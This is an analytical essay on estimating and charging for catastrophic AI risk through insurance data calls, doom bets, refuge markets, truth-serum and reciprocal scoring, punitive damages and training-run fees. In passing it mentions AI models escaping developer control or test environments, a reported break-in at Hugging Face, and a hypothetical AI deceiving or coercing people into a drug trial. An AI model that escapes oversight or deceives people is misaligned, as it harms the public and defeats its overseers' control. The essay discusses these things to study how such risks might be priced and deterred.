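The Treasury's 2025 scenario, a hypothetical attack in Newark, New Jersey, produced estimated insured losses of about $1.5 billion. The estimate for 2026 was almost ten times higher because the Treasury had imagined a different attack, so these figures do not show whether terrorism is becoming more likely.

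Elsewhere in the same report, the U.S. Department of the Treasury uses probabilities from a commercial model of cyberattacks. In one exercise, it ran 10,000 simulations of a ransomware worm that spreads through a widely used operating system. For a portfolio based on policy data from 61 insurers, the modeled loss was $3.3 billion in a 1-in-100-year case and $49.2 billion in a 1-in-1,000-year case.

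### A data call for AI

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a similar exercise for AI catastrophes. Insurers already employ people who can turn a detailed story into a loss estimate, and the government can compel nearly all insurers to take part. More than 700 companies may have participated in the terrorism data call in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a voluntary Lloyd's exercise in 2023. The entire terrorism program costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year, though this excludes the hours insurers spend on the forms.

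They also expect the scenarios to be useful before anyone adds up the losses. A detailed account of how an attack unfolds can show officials where to stop it. In the Ashburn scenario, for example, businesses with backups outside the cloud largely escape harm, which suggests a precaution regulators could require now.

An AI catastrophe could spread around the world and set off others, while the Treasury's scenarios mostly involve disasters confined to one place. Carpenter and colleagues accept that this makes the exercise harder, but argue that much of the harm would still be of kinds that insurers know, whatever the cause, such as deaths, property damage and business interruption.

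Insurers report only what their policies would pay, so as they exclude AI from more policies, their estimates of losses from an AI disaster would fall even if the danger were growing. The Treasury addressed a narrower version of this problem by telling insurers to assume that exclusions for critical infrastructure would not apply at Ashburn. An AI data call could ask for two figures, one with AI exclusions and one without, and the difference would show how much of the loss the exclusions had shifted to customers. Neither figure would include harm to uninsured people and companies, who would bear most of the cost in the Lloyd's blackout scenario.

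Carpenter and his coauthors also argue that underwriting would calm exaggerated fears by giving less weight to the least plausible catastrophes. The present data call cannot do that, because insurers must accept the scenario as given and the form has no place for them to say that they find the Ashburn attack implausible.

### Adding probabilities

*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Under its proposal, an agency writes a detailed scenario, which moves one catastrophe from the third group to the second. Underwriters then estimate how often it would happen, λ, and how much it would cost on average, ξ. The agency adds λ × ξ to its running total of expected losses, publishes the scenario and the estimates, then repeats the process.

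If underwriters put the blackout at 1 in 200 a year and $243 billion, it adds about $1.2 billion to the total. An analyst who only studies past disasters might have thought of it anyway, with some probability π. On average she misses

(1 − π) × λ × ξ

With a 30 percent chance of thinking of the blackout, she underestimates the yearly expected loss by about $850 million.

Underwriters give the frequency and the cost separately and do not quote a premium, so their answers need not include a charge for capital or profit. They also work from a much fuller description than traders on a prediction market, who might see only a sentence such as "a terrorist attack occurs in Paris". But a full description makes the probability harder to define. The chance that terrorists will blow up a cargo jet at exactly those coordinates in Ashburn, at 11 on a Tuesday morning, is practically zero, so underwriters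 have to decide how different an attack could be and still count. The agency must also avoid counting the same danger twice if two scenarios both end in a cloud outage.

Carpenter and colleagues want one group to write the scenarios and another to judge them, so that underwriters feel free to call a frightening scenario improbable. In their model, this separation helps if the underwriters' errors shrink as the scenarios get worse. Surveys of actuaries by Kunreuther and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do, since actuaries added the largest markups for vague risks when the stated probability was lowest. The actuaries were setting prices rather than estimating probabilities, but the same caution could affect both.

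The main result of *Dark Speculation*, that imagining catastrophes improves the estimate, also depends on underwriters being right on average. Suppose the true frequency of the blackout is 1 in 200 and they estimate 1 in 20. The agency's total is then too high by almost $11 billion a year, a much larger error than omitting the blackout would cause. *Dark Speculation* acknowledges that an estimate for a disaster that has not happened cannot be checked against real events. A regulator could at least include some milder scenarios, such as a day-long cloud outage, and see within a few years whether the underwriters had judged those correctly.

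Publishing the scenarios is risky because terrorists could learn from them and a misaligned AI system might choose a harmful action that its overseers had not imagined. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some of the scenarios secret, but this would prevent outsiders from checking the estimates.

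## Estimating harms after which nobody can be paid

Suppose a forecaster sees a 10 percent chance that AI will kill everyone within a year, and a sponsor will score her at the end of the year with a squared penalty. If she reports a probability x, she owes x² if people survive and nothing if they don't, so her best report is zero. Lehmann (2024) gives a milder example in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, which reviews more than 25 ways to pay for answers that nobody can check. A manager asks an adviser how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her afterwards. Her best answer is also zero, whatever she believes.

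### Paying the pessimist first

If nobody could be paid after a disaster, a bet on it can pay out beforehand. In *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the economist Bryan Caplan describes giving $100 in 2017 to Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by January 1, 2030. Under the terms, the world has not ended if any biological humans remain on the Earth's surface.

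Comparing such a bet with a safe investment converts it into a probability. Suppose the optimist pays $100 now and the pessimist promises to repay $150 in ten years. At 3 percent interest, the $100 would have grown to $134.39. The optimist therefore breaks even if the chance of repayment is 134.39 ÷ 150, or 89.6 percent, leaving about a 10 percent chance of no repayment.

That 10 percent includes every reason for not repaying. If there is a 5 percent chance that the pessimist would default even if the world survived, the chance of the disaster itself is

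1 − 0.896 ÷ 0.95 = 5.7%

If the chance of default is 10 percent, the same calculation gives less than half a percent. Default is a serious worry in these bets because, as *Doom loans* points out, a pessimist presumably plans to spend the money before the world ends and may have nothing left if he is wrong. Collateral would protect the optimist, but it would lock up the money the pessimist wanted to spend.

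The answer also depends heavily on the interest rate. For Caplan and Yudkowsky's bet, which runs for about 13 years, the break-even points are:

| Interest rate above inflation | Break-even chance of no repayment |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50% |
| 2% | 35% |
| 4% | 17% |
| 5.5% | About 0% |

Caplan gains on average if the chance is below the figure for the return he could earn elsewhere, and Yudkowsky does if it is above the figure for his borrowing rate. Someone who can borrow only at 5.5 percent above inflation would have reason to take Caplan's money no matter how safe they thought AI was. Caplan calls the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". Yudkowsky may not have been thinking about interest rates, since the terms require Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky wants the world to survive and is trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets.

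Caplan (2026), in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, reports a second bet, in which he paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500, adjusted for inflation, on the same date in 2030. With less than four years to run and interest at 2 percent above inflation, the break-even chance of the world ending is about 46 percent, up from 35 percent in the 2017 bet. The figure rose because Colbourn accepted the 2017 terms when the repayment date was closer, so the rise is not evidence that fear of AI had grown by that much.

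These bets also provide little information about what might end the world. Caplan would have offered the same odds whatever the cause, since he could not collect if the world ended. A reader's comment on Fox's *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds that a personal bet on extinction before 2040 is a bet that either extinction or one's own death will happen by then. Caplan and Yudkowsky dealt with this by passing the debt to Yudkowsky's heirs, provided they inherit more than $200 from him.

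More bettors would not remove the problem of interest rates. According to another comment on Fox's essay, Yudkowsky once proposed a market in apocalypse bets but rejected the idea after Robin Hanson pointed out how hard it is to separate the factors that set an interest rate.

### Tickets to a shelter

In *Refuge Markets*, Hanson proposes trading tickets to a refuge, which would stay valuable until just before the disaster. He imagines a refuge in a mine with years of food and power, where 50 experts live alongside 30 amateurs. It opens every six months for supplies and new residents. Each ticket gives an amateur the right to a place during a particular period, and people could buy and sell tickets years ahead.

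Ticket prices would also depend on interest rates, general wealth and the local economy. To remove these influences, *Compare Refuge, Resort* pairs each refuge with a resort that is equally spartan but offers little protection. The number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the danger.

For example, suppose a week at the resort costs $400. The chance of a disaster that week is 1 in 10,000, a ticket holder has a 50 percent chance of being inside when the doors close, and being inside raises her chance of survival by 40 percentage points. If she values her life at $10 million, protection is worth

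0.0001 × 0.5 × 0.4 × $10 million = $200

A refuge ticket then costs $600, or 1.5 resort tickets. If the danger doubles, the ratio rises to 2. But it also rises to 2 if the danger stays the same and she becomes certain of getting inside, perhaps because she now trusts the guards to honor her ticket.

Hanson thinks the tickets would be most useful for comparing policies. Some tickets could be valid only if a government adopts a geoengineering program, and others only if it does not. If the ratio is lower with the program, traders think the program makes disaster less likely. Doubts about whether guards would honor tickets would not spoil this comparison unless traders expected the policy to affect that. This is a good reply, though the refuge must also protect people equally well with and without the program.

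Fox notes that tickets are relevant only to disasters in which shelters help and people have time to reach them. This is a severe limit for AI. A refuge might protect its residents from a pandemic started with AI's help. But if a hostile AI could find and kill them anyway, a refuge ticket would be worth no more than a resort ticket, however likely the attack was. Hanson also accepts that ticket sales would not cover the costs, so someone would have to subsidize the refuges. He estimates that a shelter supporting 36 people for four years would cost $2 million, which is just under $14,000 per person per year.

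### Betting on near misses

In *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses*, Stuart Armstrong worries more about whether traders would learn than about whether anyone could collect. A trader who overestimates the risk of extinction loses a little money every year, while one who underestimates it loses nothing until the disaster, and perhaps not even then if nobody honors refuge tickets. Over time, traders would therefore lose money much more reliably by overestimating the risk than by underestimating it.

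As a remedy, Armstrong suggests markets on near misses, such as a large meteor passing between the Earth and the Moon, a conventional war involving nuclear powers, or an accident in a biotechnology laboratory. These events happen repeatedly and people survive them, so traders who are too optimistic lose money as well. For AI, a contract might count incidents like OpenAI's models breaking into Hugging Face.

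Such a market could forecast near misses well, but the chance of a catastrophe also depends on how often a near miss turns into one. Suppose traders correctly expect four serious AI escapes a year. The yearly risk of catastrophe is 0.4 percent if 1 escape in 1,000 leads to one, but about 8 percent if 1 in 50 does. That fraction has to come from outside the market, and there may be no data on it. The number of reported near misses can also mislead, because a laboratory that improves its monitoring will probably report more of them even as it becomes safer.

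### Prices that assume survival

Even a market on an event that people could survive may give the wrong probability if the event makes extinction more likely. Imagine a contract that pays $1 in 2035 if an AI system has escaped its developer's control by then. Suppose the true chance of an escape is 20 percent and half of all escapes kill everyone before 2035. Out of 100 possible futures, 80 have no escape, 10 have an escape that people survive, and 10 have no people. A trader who cares only about money she can spend ignores the last 10, so the price is

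10 ÷ (80 + 10) = 11 cents

The general rule is that the price gives the probability of the event given survival:

price = chance of the event and survival ÷ chance of survival

For events that protect people, the error is reversed, and the contract's price overstates the event's probability. Suppose governments are as likely as not to agree on a pause in AI development, and the chance of extinction before the contract pays is 4 percent with a pause and 36 percent without one. The overall chance of survival is then 80 percent, and the chance of both a pause and survival is 48 percent. A contract that pays $1 if there is a pause would trade at 0.48 ÷ 0.80, or 60 cents, although the chance of a pause is 50 percent.

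To correct these prices, a regulator would need to know the chance of extinction, which is what she wanted to find out. The error is small if extinction before the payment date is unlikely. If 0.5 percent of futures end in extinction, all of them after an escape, the contract on escapes trades at 19.6 cents, close to the true probability of 20 percent. The error would also be smaller if the contract paid immediately after an escape and extinction took several more years, since traders would have time to spend their winnings.

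### The Bayesian Truth Serum

A sponsor can also pay forecasters straight away by comparing their answers with other people's. The simplest version rewards agreement, but this gives someone with an unusual opinion a reason to hide it. To address this, *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data* (Prelec, 2004) proposes rewarding answers that are "more common than collectively predicted".

Each respondent chooses an answer and predicts what share of the others will choose each option. Her score is

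ln(x ÷ y) + α × [sum over all options of x × ln(p ÷ x)]

In the first part, x is the share of people who gave the respondent's answer, and y is the geometric mean of the predictions of that share. In the second part, x is the actual share for each option and p is the share she predicted. The second part is zero if her prediction is perfect and negative otherwise, and α sets its weight.

Suppose a panel answers yes or no to whether AI has more than a 5 percent chance of causing human extinction this century. Everyone predicts that 20 percent will say yes, and 30 percent do. With α set at 1, the scores are:

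| Answer | First part | Second part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | ln(0.30 ÷ 0.20) = 0.405 | −0.028 | 0.377 |
| No | ln(0.70 ÷ 0.80) = −0.134 | −0.028 | −0.162 |

The minority answer wins here because more people chose it than expected. In theory, people do best by answering honestly, because a person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. Someone who believes the answer is yes will expect more yes answers than someone who believes it is no, so she should also expect yes to be more common than the average prediction.

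This reasoning requires a large panel of honest people who started with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen. Lehmann reports that data on real respondents often show very different starting beliefs. The formula also doesn't use the actual outcome. If everyone on the panel had read the same mistaken report, they would have no reason to correct it based on their scores. If everyone swapped yes and no in both their answers and their predictions, every score would stay the same.

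Most experiments have tested something simpler than the formula. Researchers told people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining why, which Lehmann calls the "intimidation method". It often works. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who had to give up real money donated 44 percent of their earnings. People asked only what they would donate said 77 percent, but those also told that honest answers would earn the most said 47 percent. A similar experiment by Barrage and Lee found a weaker effect. In that one, 40 percent of people voted for a real donation, 81 percent for a hypothetical one, and 66 percent for a hypothetical one after hearing about the truth serum.

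Weaver and Prelec also ran a version in which they told participants nothing about honesty and showed them only their scores. As the survey went on, participants claimed to recognize fewer of the names that the researchers had invented. This is better evidence for the formula itself, but recognizing a name is much easier than estimating the chance of an unprecedented disaster.

The evidence on forecasting is poor. In a test on American football games, the self-described experts did slightly worse than media experts. In a study of long-term energy prices, experts who expected Australian oil prices to rise by 11 to 25 percent received high scores, as did those who expected a rise of more than 50 percent, but those in between received negative scores. None of the truth serum tests in Lehmann's review concerned a rare disaster.

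People can also learn to cheat such schemes. Gao and colleagues tested a related method, called peer prediction, by having online workers repeatedly play a simple game that paid them for matching reports. According to Lehmann, the players soon coordinated on false reports that paid more, and a control group on a fixed wage was more truthful. The game made cheating unusually easy and honesty took no effort, so a panel of anonymous experts answering once might behave better.

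Another method, choice-matching, ties the unanswerable question to one that researchers can check. A respondent's pay depends partly on how well people who gave the same long-term answer as she did do on a short-term question. For AI, the short-term question might be whether a model will escape a test environment next year. But respondents have to agree on how the two questions are related. When researchers in Warsaw paired support for solar panels with spending on reforestation, 54 percent of people thought the two went together and 25 percent thought they moved in opposite directions.

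### Reciprocal scoring

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) propose that an organizer divide good forecasters into two teams and pay each person according to how close her forecast is to the other team's median. If she expects the other team to work hard and get close to the truth, her best strategy is to do the same.

A forecaster might instead expect the others to be lazy. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters win a prize only if they all predict the same number of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero without any research, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. Once they agree on any of these, nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues show that the careful answer is the only stable one if everybody knows that at least one forecaster always does the work and careful people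 reach the same answer.

A forecaster may also know something that the other team does not, which gives her a reason to leave it out. The proposed remedy is large teams that share information. If each of 50 people independently has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 percent. Large teams would not help with a secret known only inside an AI company, because every outsider's chance of finding it could be close to zero.

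The main experiment had 1,284 participants after exclusions. In early June 2021, they forecast ten outcomes for the end of the month, including COVID-19 cases, the weather and oil prices. One group competed for $100 prizes based on what happened (ordinary scoring), another for the same prizes based on how closely their forecasts matched those of a panel of 17 superforecasters (reciprocal scoring), and a third had no reward for accuracy. On a standardized scale where lower is better, the median errors were −0.53, −0.52 and −0.34. Reciprocal scoring did about as well as ordinary scoring and clearly better than no reward. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, ordinary scoring was slightly but significantly better.

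Lehmann objects that the participants were not really predicting their peers. They could assume that superforecasters would be close to the truth, and the superforecasters were competing for prizes based on the real outcomes. A panel forecasting human extinction could not have the same incentive, because nobody could be paid if it happened.

In a second study, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 11 policies, and two combinations of policies, would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams' medians were similar, but nobody can observe how many people would have died under policies the country did not adopt. This study did concern a disaster, but one that was already under way and had produced plenty of data.

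The most relevant test for rare events is by Atanasov and colleagues, who used a method closely related to reciprocal scoring, comparing each forecast with a combination of other people's. Lehmann reports that this method improved judgments of low-probability events compared with no reward for accuracy, and did about as well as the squared penalty. This suggests that the method can motivate people to think harder about small probabilities, but the study did not test whether a whole panel might be wrong about a danger that nobody has experienced.

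*Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring for estimating such risks. Karger and colleagues' theoretical model assumes that forecasters' errors are independent and average out to zero, so it leaves out mistakes that forecasters share. The paper proposes to guard against bias by recruiting people with strong records, but those records come mostly from short-term questions about politics and economics.

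The choice of panel could matter more than the scoring. In the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, the concerned group estimated 20 percent and the skeptical group estimated 0.12 percent. Suppose a forecaster who believes 20 percent must predict the skeptics' median, with a penalty of $1,000 times the squared difference. If she knows roughly what they think, she can report 0.12 percent and owe nothing, while reporting her own belief would cost her about $40. A skeptic scored against the concerned group would have the same reason to report 20 percent.

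## Charges and damages that depend on a risk estimate

A court or regulator could use a forecasting panel's estimate to charge AI developers for the risk of harms that nobody could compensate afterwards. Market prices cannot supply this estimate, because nobody sells insurance that would pay out after such a disaster. Someone therefore has to choose a probability, and any error in it changes what developers pay.

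### Suing over near misses

Compensatory damages repay victims for what they lost, and punitive damages make the defendant pay more than that. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, proposes punitive damages that would "pull forward" a developer's liability for catastrophes into lawsuits over smaller accidents. Weil also co-wrote the AI Frontiers bond proposal.

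Weil's usual example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into joining. Some fall ill and sue. The harm is limited, but the people who deployed the system could not have been sure that its failure would be so limited. Under Weil's scheme, they would pay for the injuries and for having risked a catastrophe.

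Suppose deploying the system carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The expected cost is $1 billion. If the chance of a related accident that victims could sue over was 1 percent, the punitive award has to be

$1 billion ÷ 0.01 = $100 billion

A 1 percent chance of paying $100 billion costs the developer $1 billion on average, which matches the danger it imposed on everyone else.

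In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil gives a formula for each plaintiff's share:

S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

Each plaintiff receives N × CP ÷ CT, where N is the expected uninsurable harm (here $1 billion), CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is the total compensable harm the developer should have expected. Suppose an accident has a 1 percent chance of happening and would injure 100 people, costing each of them $100,000. The total loss would be $10 million, so CT is $100,000. CP ÷ CT is then 1, so each plaintiff receives $1 billion and all 100 together receive $100 billion.

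The last fraction adjusts for how closely the injury is related to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, the elasticity EP is 1. If they cut that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harms. A patient whom the AI deceived (EP of 1) might therefore receive five times as much per dollar of injury as one whose X-ray it misread (EP of 0.2).

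The division by the accident's probability is easy to overlook. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil imagines a 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an expected cost of $2 billion, and awards 100 plaintiffs $20 million each. That $2 billion total is right only if the accident was certain to happen. If the accident had a 5 percent chance of happening, the developer would expect to pay only $100 million, and the award should have been $40 billion. The discrepancy probably arises because Weil suggests calculating CT from the harm the system has actually done, although his formula calls for expected harm.

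### What a mistaken estimate does to the award

For a $10 trillion catastrophe, the award would be:

| Estimated chance of the catastrophe | Accident has a 10% chance | Accident has a 1% chance | Accident has a 0.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $10 trillion |

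An expert who overestimates the chances of both the catastrophe and the accident tenfold still arrives at the right award, because the errors cancel. If she overestimates the chance of the catastrophe tenfold and underestimates the chance of the accident tenfold, the award is a hundred times too large.

Weil would estimate N from tests of the AI model. For each route to catastrophe, evaluators would estimate the chance that the model is able to take it, then the chance that it would if it could. If both are 1 percent, the route has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Adding up the chances for each route gives a lower bound, since evaluators will not have thought of every route.

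Many of the awards in the table are more than any developer could pay. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a podcast interview from 2024, Weil put the largest insurance policies at around $10 billion. Suppose a developer and its insurers can pay $20 billion between them. A 1 percent chance of losing that costs $200 million on average, a fifth of the $1 billion danger. The judgment-proof problem, which the punitive damages were supposed to solve, has returned. For the developer to face the full cost, the accident's probability must be at least

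expected uninsurable harm ÷ what the developer can pay

which here is 5 percent.

Weil would address this by requiring developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. Courts would start by assuming that developers can insure only fairly small losses. A developer that bought a $100 billion policy would face ordinary damages for harms up to that amount and punitive damages only for the risk of larger ones. Nobody currently sells such a policy, but the approach would work if someone did.

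### Juries, missing accidents and the law

Trout would rather charge developers in advance. He argues that this makes better use of private information and makes it clearer to developers which risks to reduce. Punitive damages require solvent defendants, competent juries, a supply of near misses and a change in the law.

Weil accepts that the danger is hard to estimate, but replies that every policy for reducing AI risk assumes some estimate. He adds that a jury would make its estimate after seeing how the system failed and hearing experts from both sides. He told AXRP that jurors' mistakes would matter little if they were not biased in one direction, because developers respond to the award they expect.

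Juries whose awards are correct on average would deter developers by the right amount if developers could pay every award. Suppose the correct award is $100 billion, but half of juries would award $1 billion and half $199 billion. A developer with $100 billion in assets would pay $50.5 billion on average, because it cannot pay the larger award in full, so the awards would deter it only about half as much as they should.

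Jurors would also have to judge the danger as it looked when the system was deployed. Weil wants them to learn from how the system failed without concluding that a failure was always likely. They may find that difficult after days of testimony about an AI that tricked people into a dangerous drug trial.

Robin Hanson's *Foom Liability* proposes a simpler rule for AI accidents that resemble an early stage of a "foom", in which an AI rapidly improves itself and escapes control. The damages would be

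D = (M + H) × F^N

where H is the harm done, M and F are numbers that policymakers choose, and N here counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The signs include self-improvement, intentional deception and theft. With M at zero and F at 2, a $10 million accident with all eight signs would cost the developer $2.56 billion. With F at 3 it would cost $65.6 billion. Jurors would not have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but whoever chose F would have made a similar judgment for them. Weil objects that the signs are often matters of degree and that the rule weights them all equally.

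Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that punitive damages cannot deter a developer that expects no near misses. His partial answer is that near misses don't need to happen often, or at all, as long as developers expect that a dangerous system would probably cause one before causing a catastrophe.

A developer might also prevent the visible accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. In a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, Weil says the formula must therefore give the elasticity term heavy weight. In theory, the rest of the formula also discourages this behavior. If the developer cuts the chance of an accident from 1 percent to 0.1 percent and the risk of catastrophe stays the same, the award rises from $100 billion to $1 trillion and the expected payment stays at $1 billion. But if the developer can pay only $20 billion, its expected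 payment falls from $200 million to $20 million, so it would profit from preventing only the visible accidents.

The legal obstacles may be the largest. American courts generally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and constitutional limits make them reluctant to award a high multiple of the compensatory damages. In the $100 billion example, the multiple is 10,000. Weil knows of no precedent for damages based on a harm that never happened. Most states do not count the value of a lost life to the person who died, so under a literal reading of their rules, the damages for a quick and painless human extinction would be zero.

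Weil thinks that legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and that a statute would give developers fair warning. But he told AXRP that legislatures almost never pass laws that make it easier to sue. He hopes that if politicians ever seriously consider banning advanced AI, making developers pay for the risks they take will look moderate by comparison.

If a jury underestimates the risk, the developer pays too little for the danger it imposes on the public. If the jury overestimates the risk, the developer pays too much and may give up a useful product, while the plaintiffs receive a windfall. In either case, the victims of a catastrophe get nothing, so the scheme deters harm but does not insure against it. Weil suggests putting part of the damages into an AI safety fund.

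### A fee for each training run

Under Trout's plan, the government would promise to cover developers' uninsurable liabilities. In exchange, a developer would pay a fee before each training run equal to the estimated expected harm. For a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe, the fee would be $1 billion. The developer would pay it whether or not there was a near miss, so nobody would have to estimate the chance of one. Unlike the flat nuclear fee, this fee would fall if the developer made its system safer.

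The estimate would come from a survey of experts, including the developers who pay the fee. Trout would score their answers with the Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out to be more common than respondents predicted. Developers know the most about their own systems, but they save money if the survey understates the danger.

Suppose the survey has 50 respondents and the fee uses their average. A developer that believes the danger is 1 in 10,000 but reports zero cuts its own fee by a fiftieth, or $20 million. Trout would make the survey payments large enough to outweigh such savings, so this developer would have to earn at least $20 million more by reporting honestly than by lying. If it privately believed the danger was 1 in 1,000, reporting zero would save it $200 million, so the payments would have to be largest for the developers that believe the danger is greatest.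 A developer that expected many respondents to understate the danger might also earn more from the truth serum by understating it too.

Trout's other remedy is to leave a developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee. This removes the direct gain from lying, but it also discards the answer of the people who know the system best. Developers could still lower one another's fees by underreporting risk. If four of the other 49 respondents are developers and all report zero, the fee falls by about $82 million. A competitor could also raise the fee by about $184 million by reporting 1 in 1,000 when it believes 1 in 10,000.

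Developers can also influence outside experts by controlling what they see. If a developer hides a worrying test result and 45 outsiders honestly give estimates half as high as they otherwise would, the developer's fee falls by $450 million. Neither of Trout's remedies would prevent this. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Trout's fee would have the same effect unless outsiders could run their own tests. Weil's damages would also have this effect, since they depend partly on what the developer knew.

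Trout concedes that no government could pay anyone after human extinction. For that part of the risk, the fee is a corrective tax, which makes a company pay for costs it imposes on others. If a catastrophe left the government able to pay, taxpayers would cover the shortfall from a fee set too low. A fee set too high would make developers and their customers overpay, and some safe projects would never start.

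Weil doubts that such a tax would work. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, but two AI models of the same size can differ greatly in how dangerous they are, and he thinks regulators cannot tell them apart in advance. If they could, they could forbid the dangerous ones. However, the damages he proposes also require estimates of the danger at deployment and the chance of a near miss. A jury would have better evidence, but a developer is much more likely to be able to pay a $1 billion fee than a $100 billion award. Trout's fee therefore seems the stronger deterrent for the largest risks, provided the survey is roughly right.

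Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions. If four developers each give $1 million, the project receives $16 million, of which the public fund supplies $12 million. If one developer gives $4 million, the fund adds nothing. The formula favors research that several developers want, but developers might all neglect the same danger.

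### Paying potential victims in advance

In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, Soares proposes that AI companies pay the people they endanger directly. He reasons that people would usually accept some sum in exchange for a small risk to their lives, and that companies should pay everyone beforehand because nobody could collect after the catastrophe. Although he calls this insurance, the payment compensates people for a risk that they still bear.

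American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction would entitle each person to $1,000, or about $8 trillion for the whole world. A reader's comment on the essay reaches a lower figure by valuing the world at 20 times its yearly output and ignoring the value of human life. With a superforecaster estimate of a 0.38 percent chance of extinction by 2100, AI companies would owe about $100 billion a year. On the same assumptions, they would owe about $31 billion a year using one group's estimate from the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration, and $5.2 trillion using the other's.

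Other readers objected to the idea of a voluntary trade. One wrote that he would accept a 16 percent chance of death for $1 million, but would refuse any sum if he had $50 million. Since the company is endangering everyone at once, a single person who refused could block the project. Officials could set a compulsory price instead, but they would then have wide discretion to punish activities they disliked.

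Soares would also let companies pay partly with shares of the wealth their AI might create. The commenter who proposed the $100 billion figure objected that a company planning to keep 10 percent of the universe could then pay its bill by keeping 9 percent instead, without making anyone safer. Soares replied that he was illustrating a principle rather than proposing a policy. He doubts that society could run such a scheme and favors a government-enforced global shutdown of advanced AI development.

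Whoever made the risk estimate loses nothing if it is wrong. If it is too low, people receive too little for a danger most of them never agreed to bear, and if it is too high, they keep the extra money at the developer's expense.

### Making insurers bet against each other

A post on the online forum LessWrong proposes secondary risk markets, which would make estimators pay for their mistakes. In its example, Alice wants to borrow a $1,000 camera and needs someone to guarantee its value. Bob thinks there is a 5 percent chance that she will break it, and Carol thinks 9 percent. Alice buys cover from Bob for $51, on which he expects to make $1. Carol thinks he has charged too little but has no way to profit from his mistake, so the most optimistic insurer sets the price. Bob bears the loss if he underestimates the risk to a camera, but if an insurer underestimates the risk of a catastrophe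 that would bankrupt it, most of the loss falls on other people.

The proposal would require Bob to sell claims that also pay out if the camera breaks. He has to offer $10 of claims at each percentage point, and the price rises with each point. Carol buys the $40 of claims between 5 and 9 percent for $2.80. They are worth $3.60 by her estimate and $2 by Bob's, so each expects to gain 80 cents. If they kept trading, the price might settle near 7 percent, and Alice would pay about $70. She would then borrow the camera if borrowing it was worth $80 to her, but not if it was worth $60.

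If the true chance is 5 percent, Carol loses money on average, and if it is 9 percent, Bob does. The arrangement rewards accurate estimates rather than pessimistic ones, but the 7 percent figure is only a compromise between two guesses. Bob also has to set aside $2,000 instead of $1,000, and Carol now gains if the camera breaks. Bob could also buy the cheapest claims himself, and a reader suggested making him offer them to other insurers.

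The proposal's author hoped to find a market for existential risks but concluded that this market could not pay out after extinction either. For those risks, the author instead turns to ordinary liability insurance and bets on short-term questions, such as how a copyright lawsuit against AI companies will end.

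## Where risk transfer and forecasting conflict

### Naming the loser before the pool forms

An accurate forecast can make insurance impossible if it arrives before people have agreed to share a loss. Suppose two firms hold 100 each, and one of them will lose 80, with each equally likely to be the loser. If they agree beforehand to split what remains, each ends up with half of 120, or 60. If a perfect forecast reveals which firm will lose before they agree, the other firm has no reason to share, and they end up with 100 and 20.

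Seen from before the forecast, each firm then faces an even chance of 100 or 20. The average is still 60, but a cautious firm would value the gamble at less. With logarithmic utility, the textbook case in which an extra dollar matters less the more one has, it is worth as much as a certain

√(100 × 20) = 44.7

so publishing the forecast costs each firm the equivalent of about 15. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, concluded that a community of cautious people would pay a knowledgeable outsider to stay silent until they had traded. The economist Drèze had noticed the possibility earlier, according to Hatchondo (2005), in *The Value of Information with Heterogeneous Agents and Partially Revealing Prices*.

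A less certain forecast removes only part of the insurance. If it gives the first firm a 90 percent chance of being the loser, the two firms can still pool their risk, but at fair prices the first keeps 28 and the second 92. Before the forecast, each firm therefore faces an even chance of 28 or 92, which is worth about 51. Similarly, a developer whose premium rises after a bad safety rating can still insure against an accident, but it has already lost money because of the rating.

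Some people avoid information for this reason. Hatchondo describes a survey of families with a hereditary form of breast and ovarian cancer, in which 57 percent of those interviewed declined a free genetic test. They gave fear of losing health insurance as one of their reasons.

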